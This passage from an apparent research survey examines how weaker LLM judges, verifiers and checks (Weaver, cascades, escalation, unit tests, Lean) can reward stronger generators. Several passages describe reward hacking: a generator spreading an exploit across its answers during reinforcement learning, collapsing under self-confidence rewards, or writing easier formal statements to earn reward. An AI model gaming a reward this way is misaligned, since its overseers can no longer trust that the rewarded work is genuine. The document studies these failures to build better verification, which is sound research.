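Gold is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases with the verdict-only judges. When the much larger Qwen3-235B compared 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated versions, it rated the story from the verdict-only judge's generator higher in 42, which is close to chance. One successful generator also began 94% of its stories with the same line, so high ratings did not guarantee varied writing. The finding that a more accurate judge is not always more useful for training is more secure than the finding about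 which type of judge is better.

### Stronger and weaker judges in mathematics and code

Mathematics is a better test because the answers are right or wrong and we can measure how well both models solve problems. In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, on 3,000 problems with judges that did not see the reference answers. They tested it on five mathematics competitions.

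Several scores on the HMMT 2024 competition correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. This suggests that they came from one attempt per problem instead of the 16 the researchers describe, so the table also gives averages without that competition.

| Judge | Average of five competitions | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 35.7 | 39.0 |
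| Skywork scalar reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4 | 45.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case of a judge that was worse at solving problems than the generator. It solved about 3% of the problems in AIME 2024, while the generator, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 45% before training. Llama-3.1-8B has almost five times as many parameters as the generator, but using it as the judge improved the generator by only half a point. Using Qwen3-1.7B itself as the judge produced a gain of 3.6 points. Solving ability therefore predicted the gain much better than size did. A longer training run with the weaker judge might have made the generator worse.

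Differences between model families could explain part of this. The Qwen3 judges reason at length before giving a verdict, and the older Llama model was not trained to do so. The generator had its long reasoning switched off during training, so even the judge built from the same model had an advantage over it.

Extra training may add little to a weak base model. The Skywork model led public reward models on RewardBench 2, but as a reward for mathematics it did hardly better than the Llama model it was trained from. Among the stronger judges, GPT-OSS-120B did no better than Qwen3-32B, so a judge's size and solving ability seem to matter less once it is much stronger than the generator.

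Aggarwal and colleagues also report that training a judge on the generator's own answers leads to a better generator. Generators trained with a Qwen3-32B judge prepared this way scored 1.5 points higher than those trained with the prompted version, but only 0.3 points higher when HMMT 2024 was excluded. Two judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on fixed test sets of such answers, but produced slightly worse generators than the prompted version did. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge barely changed its accuracy and did not improve the resulting generator.

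These experiments can't show how far a reference answer makes up for a judge's weaker solving ability in training, because the result depends heavily on whether HMMT 2024 is included. When the judges were given reference answers, Qwen3-32B's lead over Qwen3-1.7B as a judge shrank from 3.0 points to 0.5 with HMMT 2024 included, but only from 3.8 to 3.1 without it.

In a coding experiment by Plesner and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the reward levelled off at 0.704 when training used a 4-billion-parameter verifier and at 0.871 when it used a 30-billion-parameter one. Two verifiers are too few to separate the effect of solving ability from that of other differences between them.

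*LongR* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen3 verifier on questions about long documents. The verifier estimates how much useful information the generator has drawn from a document, rather than judging an answer. An 8-billion-parameter generator scored 34.6 with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, 36.2 with a 4-billion one and 36.8 with a 32-billion one. Most of the gain from enlarging the verifier was thus achieved with one half the generator's size. This is encouraging for developers who want to use a small verifier, but finding relevant information may require a much less capable verifier than checking a proof does.

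### How far to optimise against an imperfect reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the general problem before reasoning models existed. It used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and optimised against imperfect copies of it. According to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true reward first grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised generator has moved from the original, and then levels off or falls. The usual remedy is to limit this divergence by penalising the generator for moving too far or by stopping early.

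Aouad and colleagues asked how that limit should depend on the amount of data behind the reward model. In their simplified theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, and a share a of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2aM) } )

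The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Choosing the best of 100 answers corresponds to a K of about 3.6, so with plenty of data the gain can't exceed 2.7σ. With a perfect reward model, the gain would be 2.5σ. Once K passes the second term, moving further from the original generator can't raise the limit. Only more comparisons can, and they raise it slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 24%.

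To test the law, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and built copies of it on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, they optimised by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed generator, which gives less opportunity to find new ways to exploit the reward model than training the generator does.

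The theory also leaves out the base model's ability to solve problems, because it assumes that all of the reward model's information about the true reward comes from the comparisons. A base model that can solve a mathematics problem already has a good deal of information about which answers are right, so its limit could be higher than the formula allows. The assumption is more realistic for a weak solver, and the slow growth with M suggests that making up for a weak base model with more labels would be expensive.

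### Imitating a weak model is different

Separate research seems to show that strong models can safely learn from weaker ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker models, and the strong models consistently outperformed the ones that supplied the labels.

A model that learns from labels does not have to reproduce all their mistakes. Suppose a weak model judges 1,000 answers, gets 200 of them wrong, and a strong model is trained on those judgments. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the strong model can't predict them, so the best it can do is learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its accuracy could end up far above 80%. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving every long answer, the strong model may learn the pattern too.

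In either case, the weak model made its labels before training began, so a trick that appears in one answer in a thousand can spoil only one label in a thousand. In reinforcement learning, the generator's answers determine what the judge scores next, so the same trick can spread to nearly all of them, as in the worked example above. So success at imitating weak labels is no evidence that a strong generator can safely optimise a weak judge's reward.

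The two methods can also be used in sequence. A strong model can learn to judge answers using a weaker model's labels, then provide the reward for training a generator. The strong model may become a better judge than the weaker one, but the generator can still exploit its remaining mistakes.

### What the generator contributes

The same inaccurate reward can help one generator and harm another. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 2,048 problems. For some of these problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so the checker rewarded that wrong answer and rejected the correct one.

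Most of the generators did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers corrupted as with an uncorrupted answer key. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were corrupted. The Llama models got worse once the share reached 50%.

The tolerance of the Qwen models is less surprising given that right answers can still be rewarded at a higher rate than wrong ones. With 70% of the problems corrupted, right answers earn the reward on the other 30%, and one particular wrong answer earns it on each corrupted problem. If that answer makes up less than three sevenths of a model's wrong answers, and all problems are equally hard, the true positive rate (TPR) still exceeds the false positive rate (FPR) overall. With 50% corrupted, TPR exceeds FPR unless all the wrong answers to each problem are identical. Average error rates therefore can't explain why the Llama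 models did badly.

Rahman and colleagues looked for the explanation in how the generators learn. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems with correct answers, its training reward kept rising for about 300 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points. The reward of Llama-3.2-3B peaked after 55 steps, and its accuracy rose by only 10.8 points. The Llama model gave more varied answers than the Qwen models, so a lack of exploration does not explain the difference. But its written reasoning, as rated by a language model, supported its right answers much less often. The researchers conclude that the Llama model had memorised answers without learning how to reach them.

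They then tried to repair the pretrained-only version of the same Llama model before reinforcement learning. They pretrained some copies further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only final solutions. When reinforcement learning used only eight problems, or majority votes in place of an answer key, copies made large gains only if they had been fine-tuned on full reasoning. Copies that had received both treatments did best, and improved even with 70% of the answer key corrupted. These treatments probably also made the model better at solving problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate sound reasoning as the cause.

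A capable generator can thus learn from a bad answer key, because the reward only has to strengthen abilities it already has. But training can still fail if the generator can exploit the reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded generators for being confident in their own answers, all of them eventually collapsed, including the mathematical Qwen models that had done best with wrong answer keys. Majority voting worked only for those mathematical models. With majority voting on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, but after about 500 steps it collapsed into giving the same output every time.

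## Ways to get accurate verdicts from a weaker model

Developers can't always use a stronger base model. It may cost too much to run on every answer, or the generator may already be the strongest model available. Developers then have to get better verdicts from the models they have, or find a check that depends less on any model's ability.

### More reasoning before the verdict

The simplest change is to let the judge reason for longer. In tests by Tan and colleagues, this raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench from 70.6% to 80.9%. The table also includes the medium setting, where o3-mini scored 76.6%, and shows how many pairs it got right in each subject.

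| Subject (pairs) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (154) | 97 | 96 | 104 |
| Reasoning (98) | 68 | 85 | 88 |
| Mathematics (56) | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Coding (42) | 35 | 39 | 42 |

Raising the judge's effort from low to medium helped it get 21 more pairs right, 17 of them in reasoning. Going from medium to high added another 15, but only 3 in reasoning, so most of the reasoning gain came from the first increase. Longer reasoning probably works partly by helping the judge solve the questions itself, so it still relies on the base model's ability. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that models solving problems gain less and less from extra reasoning and sometimes abandon a correct answer. A judge might abandon a correct verdict in the same way.

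Extra compute can also help to get a more precise score from the judge. A judge that marks answers from 1 to 20 gives each possible mark a probability, and most systems keep only the most likely mark. If a judge splits its probability between 14 and 15 for one answer and between 15 and 16 for another, both may end up with 15. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average the marks, weighted by their probabilities. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, where ordinary scoring produced ties in 27% of comparisons. The judge scored the successful attempt higher in 73.1% of pairs with one score token and 77.5% with twenty.

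Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. These methods keep information that a single mark loses and average out random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Letting a program do the calculation

Small models often fail as judges because they can't do the arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had two Llama models check calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply as the calculations included more numbers, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

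In one method, a small model turns each solution's reasoning into a short program and runs it. It discards the solution if the result doesn't support the answer, and a reward model scores the rest. On MATH-500, with 64 solutions per problem, a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier with this filter selected answers better than an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The program added about 610 tokens per solution to the verifier's roughly 4,430.

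Kang and colleagues also prove that a model which checks sums without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the range of numbers, while a model with a tool has to memorise none. The proof assumes that the model always gives the tool the right sum, which takes understanding on real problems. A program that follows a solution's own reasoning can confirm a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems. It also can't restore a right solution that it has wrongly discarded. The small verifiers had learned to check from larger models, and they struggled without that training.

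In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers that decide when to run code and check each solution twice, forwards from the premises to the conclusion and backwards from the answer to the conditions in the problem. They used these verifiers to choose the best of 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the chosen solution was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the untrained model was the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 45.2% to 60.6%.

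The weaker base model gained more, but it still finished 18 points behind a model half its size that is much better at mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 68.0%, and one with 0.6 billion reached 62.2%. The researchers say their size comparison uses untrained models, but the figures for the 4-billion model are those of the trained one, so only the two smaller models are comparable. Even without Python, the verifier beat the base model, so much of the gain came from the checking procedure and the training. The verifier used an average of 8,349 tokens per verdict, compared with 2,560 for the base model.

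### Training a verifier to imitate a better-informed copy

A judge finds mistakes more easily when it can see a reference answer. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to create training data without human markers. One copy of a model, the teacher, sees a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict with an explanation. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's and also rewards correct verdicts. After training, the student works without references.

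The method was tested on about 150 competition problems that Qwen3-8B could solve, but less than 20% of the time. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and Qwen3-8B revised it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as verifier, 20.6% of the final solutions were right. Trained verifiers with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters raised this to 27.4%, 26.4% and 21.7%. Before training, the two smaller verifiers had been no better than the untrained 8-billion one. After training, the 4-billion verifier nearly matched the 8-billion one, but the 1.7-billion one still lagged well behind.

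These figures reflect useful explanations as well as accurate verdicts. When the researchers replaced every verdict with the correct one, the trained verifier's explanations still raised accuracy by 3.2 points more than the untrained one's. The trained verifier's verdicts were also better. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the solutions it accepted were right.

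Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and training on examples of the teacher's writing did not help. Wu and Raghunathan think the second method failed because the student had practised only on the teacher's text, and made mistakes once its own text differed. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a similar problem can arise with the solutions a verifier sees. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may try another that contains an error that almost never appeared in the training data. In the worst case, a verifier trained on fixed examples accepts far more wrong steps than one trained on the cases its own decisions produce.

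Self-trained verification still depends on the base model, because the teacher is that same model given a reference solution. If the teacher can't find a mistake even with the solution, it can't train the verifier to catch it. The method also needs reference solutions to the training problems, which rules out training on problems that nobody has solved.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

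Several weak verifiers may be accurate when combined if they make different mistakes, but it is hard to know how much to trust each one without labelling thousands of answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

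Weaver first converts every score into a vote to accept or reject, and drops verifiers that seem too poor to help. It then uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate s, the share of answers that are right. If two verifiers i and j make their mistakes independently, their votes satisfy

P(i accepts) = s · TPR_i + (1 − s) · FPR_i

P(both accept) = s · TPR_i · TPR_j + (1 − s) · FPR_i · FPR_j

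Counting votes gives the left-hand sides without further labels. Weaver then searches for the error rates that best fit these equations, and the corresponding equations for rejections, across all pairs of verifiers.

A simpler case shows why agreement reveals reliability. Let c_ij be the amount by which P(both accept) exceeds P(i accepts) · P(j accepts), and let J be TPR − FPR, as before. The equations then give

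c_ij = s (1 − s) · J_i · J_j

so with three verifiers,

J_1² = c_12 · c_13 / [ s (1 − s) · c_23 ]

Suppose half of the answers are right, and c_12, c_13 and c_23 are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. Then J_1 is 0.6, and the same formula gives 0.4 for J_2 and 0.2 for J_3. Because the formula gives only the square of each J, it can't determine whether all three verifiers are better than chance or all worse, so methods of this kind usually assume that most are better.

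Finally, Weaver uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes into a probability that each answer is right, and picks the most probable answer. A verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% triples the odds that an answer is right when it accepts it, and divides them by seven when it rejects it. A poor verifier, with rates of 60% and 50%, multiplies the odds by only 1.2 when it accepts. Eleven such acceptances would be needed to outweigh one rejection by the good verifier, whereas a simple vote would give every verdict equal weight.

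Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, a method that weights and combines the verdicts of several models. They used it with 33 open reward models and judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, to choose among 100 answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time. Taking the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. Using an unweighted average of ten leading reward models was right 69.1% of the time, barely better than taking Llama's first answer, which was right 68.4% of the time.

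Weaver did less well with small models. With a Llama generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. The generator was also weaker, so the lower score doesn't reflect the verifiers alone. The researchers also describe fitting Weaver separately to problems grouped by their ratio of right to wrong answers. Calculating that ratio requires an answer key, so any result that relies on this grouping is better than a user without a key could expect.

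Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute. A model with only 400 million parameters, trained to predict Weaver's combined score, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of that. It was trained on 80% of the questions in each test and evaluated on the rest, so it may not work as well on other kinds of questions.

### When verifiers share mistakes

Weaver can overestimate the reliability of verifiers that share errors. Suppose half of the answers are right, and verifiers 1 and 2 are identical copies with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, so their J is 0.2. Verifier 3 is independent and has a J of 0.6. The copies always agree, so c_12 is 0.25, while c_13 and c_23 are both 0.03. The formula then gives the copies a perfect J of 1 and verifier 3 a J of 0.12.

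Real verifiers often share training data and find the same answers hard. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that assumes throughout that verifiers are independent, and a plain average of the scores beat it in seven of ten settings. Their own method searches for cut-offs between "accept" and "reject" that make the votes behave more like independent ones. It needs no labels and usually matches or beats methods that use a few, including Weaver, but it can't supply a correct verdict where every verifier is wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

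Repeating a check has the same limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if several checks all accept it. In one calculation, half of the answers are right, every check accepts all the right ones, and each check rejects 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer, the figure falls to 95.3%, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly ones that the later checks also tend to accept.

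If some mistakes get past every check, adding more checks can raise reliability only so far. When half of the answers are right and every check accepts the same 10% of the wrong ones, at most 91% of the returned answers can be right. If the checks also reject some right answers, adding more can make the results worse. Han tested the theory on synthetic data, but cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

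Han advises making the checks more different, for example by using another model family or a tool. Even that may not be enough in training. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a single verifier's mistakes are correlated across the answers in a training group, a problem that adding more verifiers to a vote does not fix.

### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger check

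A weak verifier can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a person or a stronger check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds on the weak verifier's score. The system rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the stronger check. They prove that a rule of this form gives the best trade-off between errors and use of the stronger check if the score is an accurate probability that the answer is right.

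Real scores are rarely that accurate, so the system adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The developer sets a limit α on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, and a limit β on the share of right answers that it rejects without one. If α is 5%, the upper threshold rises by 0.95 units each time the strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and falls by 0.05 units each time the check finds one that did not. These movements balance when one wrong answer in twenty scores above the threshold. The lower threshold adjusts in the same way, using right answers and β.

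The system also sends a few randomly chosen answers from the clear cases to the strong check. Without these spot checks, a system that accepted nearly everything would never detect its mistakes. Each spot check gets more weight when spot checks are rarer. If the system checks one in ten clear cases, each check leads to an adjustment ten times as large as it would if the system checked them all.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay within their chosen limits plus a margin, for any questions, generator and weak verifier. With spot checks on 10% of clear cases and a step size of 0.1, their formula gives a margin, at 95% confidence, of 34 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. In their experiments, the error rates settled close to the limits, so the formula may overstate the margin.

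In one experiment, a model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. It solved 33.6% of them with the weak check alone, and 44.2% with the strong check on every digit, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both limits set to 1%, the two-threshold rule solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks. The trade-off was less favourable on the hardest MATH problems, where the rule solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak check's scores were less decisive on these problems, as one would expect from a judge that often can't solve them.

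Even a low α does not ensure that most accepted answers are right. If a generator is right only 10% of the time and both limits are 5%, up to about a third of the accepted answers could be wrong. The limits also apply to all questions together, so most of the errors could fall in one difficult topic. Finally, the proof assumes the strong check is always right. If that check is another language model, the limits apply to disagreements with that model, which can miss some kinds of errors.

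### Unit tests and formal proofs

A program or proof can sometimes be judged without asking a model whether it looks right. Unit tests, for example, run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The result doesn't depend on how well a judge understands the code, but it covers only the inputs tested, which is why so many of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests. If a model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

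Formal proof checkers verify every step of a proof. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a proof must be precise enough for a small program called the kernel to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. The verdict depends only on whether the proof is valid, regardless of how persuasive it is or how strong a model wrote it. The kernel doesn't have a language model's blind spots, and checking many attempts doesn't make it more likely to accept an invalid proof.

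A perfect verifier can make a weak generator much more useful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, sampled repeatedly with a perfect verifier, can match Llama-3.1-70B and even GPT-4o on MATH-500 and MiniF2F. MiniF2F is a set of formally stated competition problems, so Lean can serve as the verifier there.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Suppose a model translates this as "for every n, there is a number p greater than n such that p or p + 2 is prime". Changing "and" to "or" makes the statement easy to prove, since there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture. Someone also has to check that the proof contains no placeholders or added assumptions, though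 software can do most of this.

Comparing a statement with a question still takes understanding, and a weak model may do it badly, but it is a much smaller task than checking a long proof. If a person chooses the statement in advance, they have to check it only once, however many proofs the generator attempts. Letting the generator write the statement is riskier, especially in reinforcement learning, because it could earn rewards by writing statements that are easier to prove than the original.

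Formal checking also makes the generator's task harder, because the generator has to write its argument in Lean. A failed attempt shows only that the text is not a valid proof; the underlying idea may be right and the theorem true. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that not every proof can yet be put into Lean, and Balcan and colleagues add that formal methods don't directly extend to many of the areas where people use language models. A proof checker can't settle whether an experiment was well designed or whether software does what its users need unless someone first turns the question into a precise statement.

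### Costs and remaining errors

| Method | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | more tokens per verdict | mistakes on problems the judge can't solve even with more time |
| Finer or repeated scoring | access to token probabilities, or several evaluations per answer | mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Code that filters solutions | about 14% more tokens than the verifier alone in *T1* | correct calculations of the wrong quantity, and right answers lost to the filter |
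| Two-way checking with Python | about three times the tokens in *AgentV-RL*, plus training | faulty reasoning that the base model doesn't recognise |
| Self-trained verification | reference solutions and a training run | mistakes the base model can't find even with the solution |
| Weaver | dozens of verifiers on every answer, and a few labels | mistakes that many verifiers share |
| Escalation | strong checks on doubtful answers, plus spot checks | confident mistakes by the cheap verifier, possibly concentrated in one topic |
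| Unit tests | writing and running the tests | faults on inputs that no test covers |
| Lean | a formal statement and a formal proof | statements that don't match the question, and valid arguments that nobody has formalised |
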